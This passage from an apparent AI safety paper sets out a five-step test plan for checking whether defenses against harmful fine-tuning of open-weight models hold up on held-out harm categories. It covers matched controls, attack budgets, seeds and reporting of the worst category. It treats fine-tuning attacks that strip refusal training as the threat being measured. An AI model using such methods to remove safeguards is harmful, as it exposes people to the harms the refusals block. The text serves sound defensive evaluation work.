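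This approach still depends on transfer, because a developer who wanted open weights to resist all unapproved training would have to build the defense from a sample of unapproved tasks and hope it extended to the rest. Approved domains can also contain harms. For example, malware would be hard to exclude from a model that users may train to program. The approach seems more practical for hosted fine-tuning, where the provider can inspect each dataset and reject anything outside the approved domains, although harmful examples could still go unnoticed among approved ones.

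### A test plan

Most defenses currently depend on some kind of list, so any claim that a defense covers unlisted harms needs testing. The steps below start with the easiest and most informative.

1. **Choose the splits by distance.** Measure how far each candidate category is from the others, using gradients and short cross-category attacks on the undefended model, and hold out some distant categories as well as close ones. Remove examples that also carry a held-out label. Check that the original model refuses the held-out requests, and whether it could carry them out. Fix the splits and the threshold for failure before building any defense. The immunization framework suggests the original model's harmfulness before any attack as the threshold. It also mentions a looser one, that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack, but does not count this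 as a real defense.

2. **Run matched controls.** Build one version of the defense with the held-out category and one without it, using the same total number of examples and equal effort on tuning. Attack both, and an undefended model, with the same data. If the matched version fails, weaken the attack until the defense holds, or stop there.

3. **Widen the difference level by level.** Start with new examples, then try a new category from the same dataset, familiar categories from a new dataset, and new categories from that dataset. New formats and knowledge domains come after that. A defense that fails on familiar categories from a new source has little chance on unfamiliar ones, so the evaluator can often stop early.

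4. **Repeat over seeds and budgets.** Build each version at least three times with different seeds. Vary the learning rate from one too low to teach the model anything to one high enough to ruin it, and vary the number of steps as well. For RepNoise on BeaverTails, leaving out each of the 14 categories in turn would take 15 versions, including one with all the data, or 45 builds with three seeds. Attacking at three budgets would take 294 runs. At the prices Rosati and colleagues give, the total is about 540 Canadian dollars, or roughly 16,600 with a search over 40 settings for every attack.

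5. **Report the worst category.** An average over 14 categories can hide one that fails completely, and an attacker needs only one. The worst result can also be bad luck. If a defense fails with one seed in three whatever its construction data, and the evaluator builds it once per category, the chance of at least one failure among 14 is 99.7%. The evaluator should therefore average over the builds and repeat the worst category with new seeds. The report should give the number of categories tested separately and the bound that follows from it, and name the harms, sources and formats left untested. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed state which risks they leave out.
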